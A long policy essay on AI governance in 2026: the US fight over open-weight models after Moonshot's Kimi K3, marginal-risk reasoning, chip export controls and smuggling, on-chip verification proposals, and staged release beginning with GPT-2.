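These arguments became urgent in Washington in July 2026. On the 16th, Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 and promised to release its weights on the 27th. The model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, which creates the parts of a website that users see, though Moonshot said K3 still trailed the most powerful closed models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Froman in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that K3 was the best open-weight model.

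Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the US government were again considering measures that would amount to a ban on Chinese open models. Officials had looked at several in 2025:

- The Commerce Department could put Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access to their models without a licence.
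- An executive order could let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed their security and accepted liability for a breach.
- Security agencies could publish a warning about the laboratories, which would discourage companies from using their models.
- New rules could treat the models as a threat to domestic supply chains.

Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation had stopped all four. Some of those officials had since left, and K3 gave supporters of regulation a new reason to try. One source told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI laboratories or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models. This is weak evidence against any particular company, since the source was anonymous and "allies" could mean almost anyone.

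That week the administration settled on a narrower public position. It supported open weights but accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable through distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Outsiders disagreed about how much of K3's performance distillation explained. Dean Ball, the OpenAI strategist who had attacked the idea of a world dominated by open weights, did not think distillation could account for it.

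The industry letter followed on 24 July, asking policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely, to give startups and researchers more access to compute, and to treat ordinary distillation as a legitimate technique. It conceded that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

The 25 original signers included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, though neither had released the weights of its best models. A later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 250 organisations, including Amazon and SpaceX. Many of the signers would profit from what they were asking for. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, Microsoft and Amazon rent them out, and hundreds of software companies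 would like cheaper models to build on.

Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that refused. Sacks and others accused it of using safety as an excuse to protect its business. On 27 July, the day Moonshot released K3's weights as promised, Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

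Amodei explained his position through two fears. The greater one is that an authoritarian government builds more powerful AI than the United States and uses it for military dominance or repression. Whether such a model is open hardly matters here, and the worst one might be a secret model that only an army can use. His second fear is that someone uses a powerful model for a cyberattack or a biological attack, or that the model itself pursues the wrong goals. Open weights can make this worse, but a ban on their use by American companies would not help, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He asked for three other measures:

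- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and should act against smuggling.
- It should deter industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips would otherwise allow.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should go through mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. To be effective, this would have to apply worldwide, including in China.

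He agreed with the signers that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. He disagreed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

*Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, an analysis by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, objects that Anthropic sells its own models for American government and defence use. Anthropic's complaint about China is therefore that the wrong state might have the capability, which may be sound American policy but is not an argument about safety. This criticism seems fair for the first two measures, which would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. It has less force against the third, which would apply to Anthropic too.

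The results of the proposed tests would depend heavily on how testers treat safeguards. If they test an open model with its safeguards in place, they miss what users can do after removing them. If they remove the safeguards first, the model can pass only if it lacks the dangerous ability, while a closed model with that ability can pass because its safeguards are good. The same test could therefore block the most capable open models and let equally capable closed ones through. Amodei responds that tests should determine whether anyone can reduce the added risk of open weights, and he mentions recent research, partly by Anthropic, on training models in separable modules as a promising method.

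No ban had come by early August, when a source told Axios that restrictions on the use of Chinese models were still being negotiated (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

### Openness and control in China

The day after Moonshot unveiled K3, China's leader, Xi Jinping, said at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some foreign observers took this as a promise that Chinese companies would keep releasing their weights, but Webster thinks they read too much into one line. Xi's next point was that countries should "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability", and Chinese leaders have long paired development with security in this way. The phrase about openness dates from a 2017 plan for AI, before large language models existed.

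The Chinese government could stop companies from releasing weights, so it has presumably judged the releases acceptable so far. Webster gives several likely reasons. Open models put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, help startups attract investors and staff, and undercut the prices of American companies. They also suit developers who are short of chips, because foreign users can run the models on their own chips. He doubts that fear of dissidents will end the policy, since the state already watches the platforms where they would have to organise. He thinks the models' growing ability to carry out cyberattacks is a more plausible reason for ending it.

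Officials were considering limits even before K3. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported on 8 July that they had discussed the idea with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but not access through a website or an app.

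China's draft revision of its catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports has lenient rules for open release. In iFeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson said that companies releasing AI technology as open source would get automatic licences almost as soon as they applied. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt. But the draft would also prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities. A general-purpose model may be good at both, so the effect on open release depends heavily on how officials define the controlled technologies.

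Exporters had to register certain transfers from the day of the announcement. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing, according to an account affiliated with Chinese state television cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro the following month, so the new procedure did not end open releases. But the government now learns of a release beforehand, and it could make approval less automatic later. People outside China who rely on Chinese weights as protection against American companies therefore depend on a policy that Beijing can change, although they would keep the models they have already downloaded.

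### Marginal risk

Opponents of open weights object that nobody can recall the weights after release and that users can remove the safeguards, and supporters cannot deny either point. A developer usually teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests through further training, which adjusts the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights can undo much of that work by training the model a little more on examples in which it complies. The developer of a closed model can also check requests before they reach the model, but someone who runs an open model themselves can leave out such a filter.

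The usual reply is that much of the harm people do with an open model would have happened anyway. What counts is the marginal risk, the harm that a release adds:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose a thousand people want to write a certain kind of malicious program. 50 of them would succeed using search engines and existing models, and 60 would succeed if a new model were released. The release therefore adds ten successes, even if all 60 people used the new model. If another developer would publish an equally good model six months later anyway, the release adds only the extra successes in those six months.

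In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a procedure for assessing marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what already exists. An analyst first names a specific threat and asks how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences work. She then looks for evidence of what open models add, and asks how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk. She also has to state her assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues applied this procedure to earlier studies of misuse, they found the research insufficient to show how large the marginal risk was.

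Under this test, it is not enough to show that an open model will explain something dangerous if the same explanation is in a library book. The result depends heavily on what the analyst compares the model with. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3's cyber abilities were significantly below those of other frontier models, but those stronger models were closed and had safeguards. For an attacker without access to them, the relevant comparison is with the best model he could already download, and Uren thought K3 was a significant advance on the open models of that April.

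Several releases can also each pass the test and still add up to a large risk. If each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point over the last, twenty releases raise it by twenty points. Analysts can account for this cumulative risk by measuring every model against the same starting point, but then a developer may have to hold back a model because of what its competitors have already published.

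The reply also doesn't answer the objection that open weights cannot be recalled. If the developer of a closed model underestimates the danger, it can withdraw the model or tighten the safeguards when harm appears. With open weights, the harm continues until defences can stop it, and users may meanwhile find ways to make the model more capable than it was when tested. Irreversibility is therefore part of the marginal risk, and it increases that risk when nobody is sure what a model can do.

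How much larger depends on the threat. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the same model to find and repair weaknesses, as the letter's signers stress, and the Hugging Face case supports them. Amodei expects biology to be different because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with ordinary materials, while a defence would take years even at the pace of Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine programme.

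The signers want "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release. Waiting for demonstrated harm is defensible when the first incidents are likely to be small and people can repair the damage. It is a poor rule for pandemics, because the first incident could be catastrophic.

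## The case for controlling advanced chips

The dispute over open weights is about what to do with a dangerous model after someone has trained it. A government that controls the supply of chips can act earlier, by deciding who may own or rent enough hardware to train a frontier model. It doesn't have to read anyone's code or decide which ideas are safe to publish.

Sastry and colleagues doubt that rules on the use of finished models could prevent the worst harms. Running one copy of a model takes few chips, so inspectors would struggle to find every copy, and criminals or foreign spies who steal the weights of a closed model won't obey rules about using it. The harm may also depend little on how much a model is used, since someone who designs a pathogen with a single copy can email the design to anyone. They conclude that governments must also regulate training, and that regulating compute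 is the most practical way to do it.

### Four properties of compute

Their argument is based on four properties:

- Large amounts of compute are detectable. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in a building with heavy cooling and a large power supply. A cluster of 40,000 H100s (the H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that serves as the usual yardstick) draws something like 55 megawatts, about as much as 45,000 American homes.
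- Compute is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can shut other people out of it.
- Compute is quantifiable. Anyone can count chips, and manufacturers publish how many operations a chip performs per second, how much memory it has and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nobody can measure a researcher's talent this way, and citation counts are a poor substitute.
- The supply chain is very concentrated, so a government that wants to control chips has to deal with only a few companies.

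Sastry and colleagues used judgement rather than measurement to rate compute, data, algorithms, talent and finished models on the same four properties. Only compute rated high on all four. They rated finished models low on detectability and quantifiability.

The four properties make compute easy to govern. But governing it prevents harm only if building a dangerous model takes a lot of compute, and that is much less certain.

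### From lithography machine to rented chip

Making an advanced chip requires a lithography machine, which uses light to print circuits onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, whose very short wavelength allows the finest circuits. These machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

ASML sells the machines to foundries, factories that make chips to other companies' designs. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. In 2020 it had about 90 percent of the contract market for technology of 10 nanometres and below, and Samsung of South Korea had the rest. (The nanometres are now a label for a generation of technology and no longer describe the size of anything on the chip.)

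The leading designer is Nvidia, an American company that had more than 90 percent of the market for data-centre GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024. Engineers first developed GPUs, or graphics processing units, to draw images and later found that these chips suited AI training. The 90 percent figure leaves out the AI chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. At the end of the supply chain, a few large cloud companies buy chips in bulk and rent them out by the hour.

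A government can intervene at each step, but some measures take effect faster than others. A country that cannot buy lithography machines may need many years to develop its own, although it keeps the chips it already has. A ban on chip sales can start to hurt within months. A cloud provider can shut out a customer in minutes if it knows who the customer is.

Building a rival to ASML or TSMC is so expensive that supply grows slowly. This makes the chip supply chain easier to control for now, but it also gives any country that loses access a strong reason to build its own.

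### Export licences and legal thresholds

An export licence is government permission to send a listed product to a particular place or buyer, or for a particular use. Under its foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so a Taiwanese factory may need an American licence to send a chip to China.

Compute thresholds in law usually determine which developers have extra duties, rather than forbidding anything. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes the two figures that the European Union uses. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities and therefore poses a "systemic risk", though the developer can contest this. The European Commission treats 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model counts as general-purpose AI, if the model can generate text, images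 or video. SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, applies above 10^26 FLOP.

A developer or a regulator can estimate the training compute of a language model from two numbers:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a fragment of text. Processing one takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. For models that use only some of their parameters at each step, the formula counts only the active ones. A model with 10^12 active parameters and 2 × 10^13 tokens of training text therefore needs

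6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second gets through about 3.1 × 10^21 in 90 days, so the developer needs about 39,000 chips for that time. The same arithmetic translates the legal thresholds into chips:

| Training compute | Legal meaning | Chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU sign of a general-purpose model | 32 |
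| 10^25 FLOP | EU presumption of systemic risk | 3,200 |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's frontier threshold | 32,000 |
| 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | the example above | 39,000 |

The example is above all three thresholds, but some important models are not. DeepSeek built R1, the model that alarmed Washington in January 2025, on a base model with 37 billion active parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the base model, a third of the EU's higher threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 104 billion active parameters. If we assume Moonshot trained it on 20 trillion tokens, it took about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just above that threshold.

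### Checks on customers and inside chips

Banks must verify their customers' identities to make money laundering harder, and cloud providers could make similar checks. A provider would verify which company is renting its chips and who owns it, and would report any customer that rents enough computing power for a frontier training run. The provider wouldn't have to read the customer's data, because it already counts chips and hours for billing.

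A determined customer can hide behind a shell company or split the work among several providers. Sastry and colleagues therefore also discuss an international register of AI chips, which could help an inspector notice that a company has bought 10,000 chips but can show only 6,000.

Engineers have also proposed several ways to build checks into the chips themselves:

- To verify its location, a chip answers a message from a server in a known place and signs the answer with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A late answer proves little, since the connection may just be slow.
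- To verify its use, a chip keeps a signed record of the work it has done, which an inspector can compare with what the owner declared. Engineers call this attestation.
- Under offline licensing, a chip performs a set number of operations and then stops until its owner enters a new code from the licensing authority.
- A chip could also exchange data at full speed only with a fixed group of other chips. Its owner could still run models on it, but could not easily join many small groups into one large training cluster.

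Of these checks, the ones that need new hardware are the furthest from use. Companies also already own millions of chips without such checks and will keep running them for years. An owner can try to tamper with a chip, so designers have to protect the secret key against someone with a laboratory and plenty of time.

Some people want to use the same tools to stop frontier training altogether. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", an international system for preventing training runs above an agreed size. Most of its mechanisms come from researchers at MIRI, the institute that gave up on its closed research and turned to policy. One co-author works for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development.

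They compare the system to income tax. States would first agree on limits, much as a tax code defines what people owe. Licences and limits built into chips would block most violations in advance, much as employers withhold tax before paying wages. Inspectors would then audit supply chains and computer logs to catch the rest. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention two limits common in such proposals: 10^25 FLOP for a training run, and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster, or about 100,000 H100s at full speed.

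They acknowledge that the political will does not exist yet and that some of the technology is still missing. A pause would require at least the United States and China to accept limits on themselves. In the only large trial of chip controls so far, one of those countries has instead imposed limits on the other.

### American export controls, 2022 to 2026

The first American rules, from October 2022, covered chips that were both fast at calculating and fast at exchanging data with each other. Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800 for China. They calculated almost as fast as the restricted chips but exchanged data more slowly, so they were legal. DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 on 2,048 H800s in less than two months.

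In October 2023 the government closed this gap by limiting chips' total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that also covered some model weights.

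The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule. Its policy on sales to China also changed repeatedly. In April 2025 it stopped exports of the H20, another chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, but it reversed that decision in the summer. In December it said that approved Chinese customers could buy the much more powerful H200. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, describes a clear long-term trend towards tighter controls, though one that has moved "in fits and starts".

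Throughout this time, a Chinese company could rent chips that it was not allowed to buy. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, advised in January 2009 that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and confirmed this in 2014. This policy made sense when people mostly rented computers to run websites and office software. By 2026 it let a developer in Beijing lawfully train a model on Nvidia's best chips in Malaysia.

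A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency explained that it wanted to bring remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster sets out the main points:

- A company needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers. The same applies to customers from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo, and a customer's nationality depends on where its ultimate parent company has its headquarters.
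- Data centres that share work over a network count as one.
- Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.
- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, because the government fears that buyers there will pass the chips on.

An H100 has a TPP of just under 16,000, so the limit is equal to about 750 H100s, or fewer of Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell chips. At the speed in the worked example, 750 H100s would take almost 13 months to perform 10^25 operations. Without a licence, a Chinese developer can still rent enough chips to run experiments and train small models, but not enough to train a frontier model quickly.

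The same document formally abolished most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights, which had never been enforced. The government extended its control over chips and gave up its control over weights, which fits Sastry and colleagues' view of what governments can control.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Restricted chips have reached China illegally, but nobody knows how many. Gomes reports that by December 2025 the US Department of Justice had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers to hide their destination. At about $30,000 per chip, that is roughly 5,300 chips. If all of them were in one cluster, they could perform 10^25 operations in about two months.

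This figure comes from one case, so it is a minimum. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate would supply three and a half clusters like the one in the worked example, but the low estimate would not supply even one. This wide range makes it hard to tell whether smuggling is a minor or major source of Chinese compute.

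Nvidia long denied that its most advanced chips were being smuggled into China. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

Much of the Senate hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Huang said he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. He said Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want Nvidia to look into some of the chips at Megaspeed's data centres, and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang, who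 had a relationship with a Megaspeed executive, said that Nvidia, like everyone else, was learning from media reports about companies that may have worked with Megaspeed.

Huang's admission shows that smuggling happens, but not how much. His account of Megaspeed is more useful because it shows a limit to the claim that compute is detectable. Although a working cluster of 40,000 chips is hard to hide from an intelligence agency, a few thousand chips in crates are easy to hide from their manufacturer. If Huang's account is right, Nvidia could not find out where its chips were without the customer's help. Location checks inside the chips would address this problem directly.

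In Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said in his opening statement that ways around the controls included smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access. He said Chinese developers were reportedly using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Such rentals had not needed a licence until the month before the hearing, so some Chinese use of Nvidia chips abroad is evidence of a gap in the rules rather than of companies breaking them.

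### The effect on Chinese developers

Moonshot's behaviour suggests that a shortage of chips is holding it back. It stopped taking new subscriptions for Kimi K3 within days of unveiling the model. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) links this to China's wider difficulties in getting AI chips. The same month, the company was reportedly looking for more Blackwell chips for its next model, Kimi K4, which would be much larger than K3 (Chen, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*).

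The November rule seems to have had an effect within days. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for access to Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to two sources cited in The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At late-November rental prices for the B300, a Blackwell chip, that sum would rent about 2,400 chips for a year, far above the new limit.

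The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and that this gap is expected to grow to a year or more if the company loses all its overseas computing power. Z.ai missed its planned November release of a model called GLM-5.5, and the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later.

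These forecasts come from anonymous people and were made a week after the rule took effect. Z.ai's delay also began before the rule, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. Z.ai has since released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, the company says, matches models three or four times its size. If so, the shortage is also pushing Chinese developers to become more efficient.

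Kimi K3 is hard for either side to use as evidence. It came close to the leading American models although Moonshot had much less compute, but Yu (2026) reports in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* that Moonshot faced allegations of using export-controlled Nvidia hardware. Enforcement failed if the allegations are true, and otherwise a developer can get near the frontier with fewer chips than supporters of the controls had hoped.

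China can also make its own chips. Its largest foundry, SMIC, cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines, so it prints fine circuits with older machines in several passes. This takes longer and spoils more chips. Huawei sells AI processors made this way, and Chinese developers use them.

But domestic chips probably can't fully replace Nvidia's yet. If Moonshot could get enough good Chinese chips, it would have little reason to rent Nvidia's in Indonesia or to expect its releases to take twice as long. This may change, partly because of the controls. Every Chinese company that loses access to Nvidia becomes a potential customer for Huawei, which can spend the income on better chips. The November rule is meant to slow this by making it harder for foreign foundries to accept orders for advanced chips from designers that the US government has not approved.

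### Efficiency, small models and distributed training

Even perfect enforcement would become less useful if developers needed fewer chips each year. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, cites an estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 13 months. This means that after 8.4 months, a developer needs only half as much compute to reach the same level of ability. The time until a training run of size C shrinks below a threshold T is then

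months = 8.4 × log2(C ÷ T)

For the example of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the EU's threshold of 10^25, this gives 30 months, with a plausible range of 19 to 47 months. After about four years, the same model would need only 750 chips for 90 days, the number a Chinese company may rent without a licence. The estimate comes from 2024, and developers now use AI for much of their research, so efficiency may be improving faster than it was then.

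Regulators can lower their thresholds to keep up. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts regularly review the threshold and lower it whenever a new model reaches a known level of ability with less compute. The European Commission can already change its threshold without going back to the full Parliament. However, every reduction brings more organisations under the rules. Sastry and colleagues want controls to leave small-scale computing alone, but a threshold that keeps falling would eventually cover universities and ordinary companies.

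How much more efficient training weakens chip controls depends on their purpose. If the United States wants to stay ahead of China, efficiency doesn't matter much, because the country with more chips can use the same improvements and still train the better model. If the aim is to keep everyone from building a model that can help design a pandemic virus, efficiency is a much bigger problem, because such a model is equally dangerous whether or not somebody else has a better one. Chip controls can delay that model, but they probably can't prevent it for good.

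Chip controls already can't stop people from training small models or making small changes to large ones. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. People can also compress open-weight models to run on a home computer. When a company with plenty of chips publishes its weights, everyone else can skip the expensive training that the controls are meant to limit. Chip controls therefore do little to prevent misuse unless the companies that have the chips also withhold dangerous weights.

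Developers might also spread training over many sites. Normally the chips in a cluster exchange their results after every step, which requires very fast connections. In distributed training, each site works alone for many steps before exchanging a compressed summary of what it has learned. In 2024 Prime Intellect used chips on three continents to train a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens this way. That took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, 2,000 times less than the worked example, so it is weak evidence that the method would work at the frontier.

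If it did, a developer could divide 39,000 chips among 52 data centres with 750 each. The American rule addresses this by counting together data centres that share work over a network, but a regulator would first have to discover that 52 separate companies, perhaps in a dozen countries, were working for the same customer. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on this counting method before the public consultation closes on 19 January 2027.

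### Concentrated and shared control

A government that decides who gets chips also has power over people who have done nothing dangerous. Sastry and colleagues list concentration of power among the main risks of compute governance. Five of the nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, which would benefit if it became harder for others to train large models, though that doesn't make their argument wrong.

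The November rule is an example of this risk. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the new licence requirement for shipments to Malaysia, Brazil and the other three countries, as long as the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore build a data centre in Brazil more easily than a Brazilian one can. This makes Brazil more dependent on American companies, though the US government can argue that it has more leverage over them if they pass chips on.

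Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, objected to restrictions of this kind before the rule came out. Gomes argues that people who cannot get AI legally turn to smugglers, foreign cloud services or models that no regulator has checked, so restrictions can leave a government with less control and less knowledge of what people are doing. The smuggling cases support this argument, but most so far involve a country that the United States is deliberately shutting out. Gomes would need more evidence to show that the same thing happens in countries with milder restrictions.

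Export powers can also hurt companies at home, as happened when Anthropic had to take Fable and Mythos offline. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the company shut out every customer, not only foreigners, because it could not check each user's nationality in real time.

One answer is to share the power through multiparty control, which Sastry and colleagues discuss. A large training run would then need the consent of several parties. With offline licensing, for example, a chip could accept a new code only if at least three of five authorities had signed it, so no authority could shut down a rival's chips or approve a dangerous project alone. Requiring all five signatures would give each authority a veto over everyone's training, while requiring only one would let a developer rely on the most lenient authority.

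The designs would also have to be public. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chip contained a hidden way to track it or switch it off, which Nvidia denied. Governments would be foolish to trust a secret American switch inside chips that their hospitals and banks use. An open standard would at least let engineers anywhere check that a chip reports only what everyone has agreed to, though they would also need a way to confirm that the factory followed the published design.

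Gomes would have an international body check chips, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. The comparison is encouraging because rival states have let the agency's inspectors in for decades, but it also shows how unequal such a system can be. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the agency helps to enforce, recognises five countries as nuclear powers and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. An AI treaty that let current leaders keep their computing clusters and capped everyone else's would have the same flaw.

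Shared control of advanced chips could therefore limit the concentration of power, but nobody has set it up. One government runs the existing controls, and it can change them at short notice and exempts its own companies from part of them.

### How to tell whether the controls work

Moonshot's release dates will be one test. It unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, so at its usual pace the next major model is due around January 2027. A release on time would prove little, because data centres that already serve Chinese customers can keep doing so until mid-February, and Moonshot may have finished training the model by then. The following model's release date will be a better test.

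Even a long delay in Chinese releases could have a cause other than the chip controls, since American companies have made distillation harder at the same time. Developers of open-weight models in America and Europe face the same obstacles to distillation but can buy all the chips they can afford. If Chinese releases slow down and American and European ones don't, the chip controls are probably responsible.

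Smuggling is harder to judge, because prosecutors may bring more cases either because they have become better at finding smugglers or because there are more smugglers to find. Random inspections would give a clearer answer. If inspectors looked for 400 randomly chosen chips that Nvidia had sold to buyers in Southeast Asia and could not find 20 of them, about 5 percent of all such chips would be missing, give or take two percentage points. Inspectors could repeat the inspections each year to see whether enforcement was improving.

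Prices would also help show whether the controls work. If they do, restricted chips should cost much more on the Chinese black market than elsewhere. A shrinking gap would suggest that smugglers are getting more chips through, or that Chinese buyers have found a domestic chip they like as much.

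## The case for staged and selective access

Chip controls affect who can train a frontier model, but the developer still has to decide who may use it. It can run the model on its own computers, let a few people use it there, and admit more when it has evidence that this is safe. This is a middle option between withholding the model entirely and releasing its weights to everyone.

Structured access lets people use a model through "controlled, arm's length interactions" (Shevlane, 2022, *Structured Access*). The developer must limit what people do with the model and stop them from altering or copying it to escape those limits. In a staged release, the developer starts with a weaker version or a smaller group of users and watches for harm before going further. OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 and structured access in 2020.

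### GPT-2 in stages

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a short prompt for several paragraphs. One prompt was two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and the model's continuation included a fictional biologist from the University of La Paz who studied them. OpenAI published only a small version because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media.

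The fullest account of what followed is Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers. A senior OpenAI employee recalled people telling him not to release GPT-2 before the American elections of November 2018. He also gave two reasons for holding it back that had less to do with the model itself. The staff wanted researchers to get used to withholding work before stronger models made it necessary. They had also seen Google researchers list writing long, realistic articles among the "exciting" uses of a similar model, and they wanted to point out the risks first.

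OpenAI had no fixed schedule at the start and only began to call its policy "staged release" in May. The dates and sizes below for OpenAI's versions come from its report on the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019).

| 2019 | OpenAI | Others |
|---|---|---|
| February | publishes 124 million parameters | |
| May | publishes 355 million | Researchers in Seattle publish the code and small versions of Grover, a similar model built to write fake news |
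| June | | A student in Germany announces a copy of the largest model, but does not publish it |
| August | publishes 774 million | Two students at Brown University publish a model close to the largest GPT-2 |
| September | | The software company Salesforce publishes a model with 1.6 billion |
| November | publishes 1.5 billion, the full model | |

The student in Germany was Connor Leahy, an undergraduate who had spent about 200 hours on his copy. He said he would publish it unless somebody changed his mind. Jack Clark, the head of OpenAI's policy team, told him about Russian disinformation campaigns, but Leahy still leaned towards publishing. Then a researcher at MIRI told him that GPT-2 would probably do little harm, but that it mattered whether laboratories with far more dangerous systems would later feel free to take their time. Leahy did not want to break the custom of waiting, so he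 kept his model private. It turned out to be much weaker than the original.

Google and Nvidia both helped others to copy GPT-2 while avoiding bad publicity. Google's cloud business gave Leahy free computing power that he estimated was worth $43,000, and offered him a bigger machine when the first one proved too small. The Brown students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, got about $500,000 worth from the same programme. They wasted most of it, because the first of their ten models was the best, and Gokaslan thought a patient person could have managed with less than $10,000. He told Shevlane that Google wanted people to publish research that ran on its own chips, and that it asked the students to release their model quietly. Nvidia, which sells competing chips, kept the weights of its own large language model private but published code that made such models much easier to train.

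Several companies followed OpenAI's lead. Hugging Face and the Israeli company AI21 each trained a similar model and held back the larger versions, although AI21 thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger. Shevlane estimates that four to seven months passed before a malicious person could have downloaded something like the full GPT-2.

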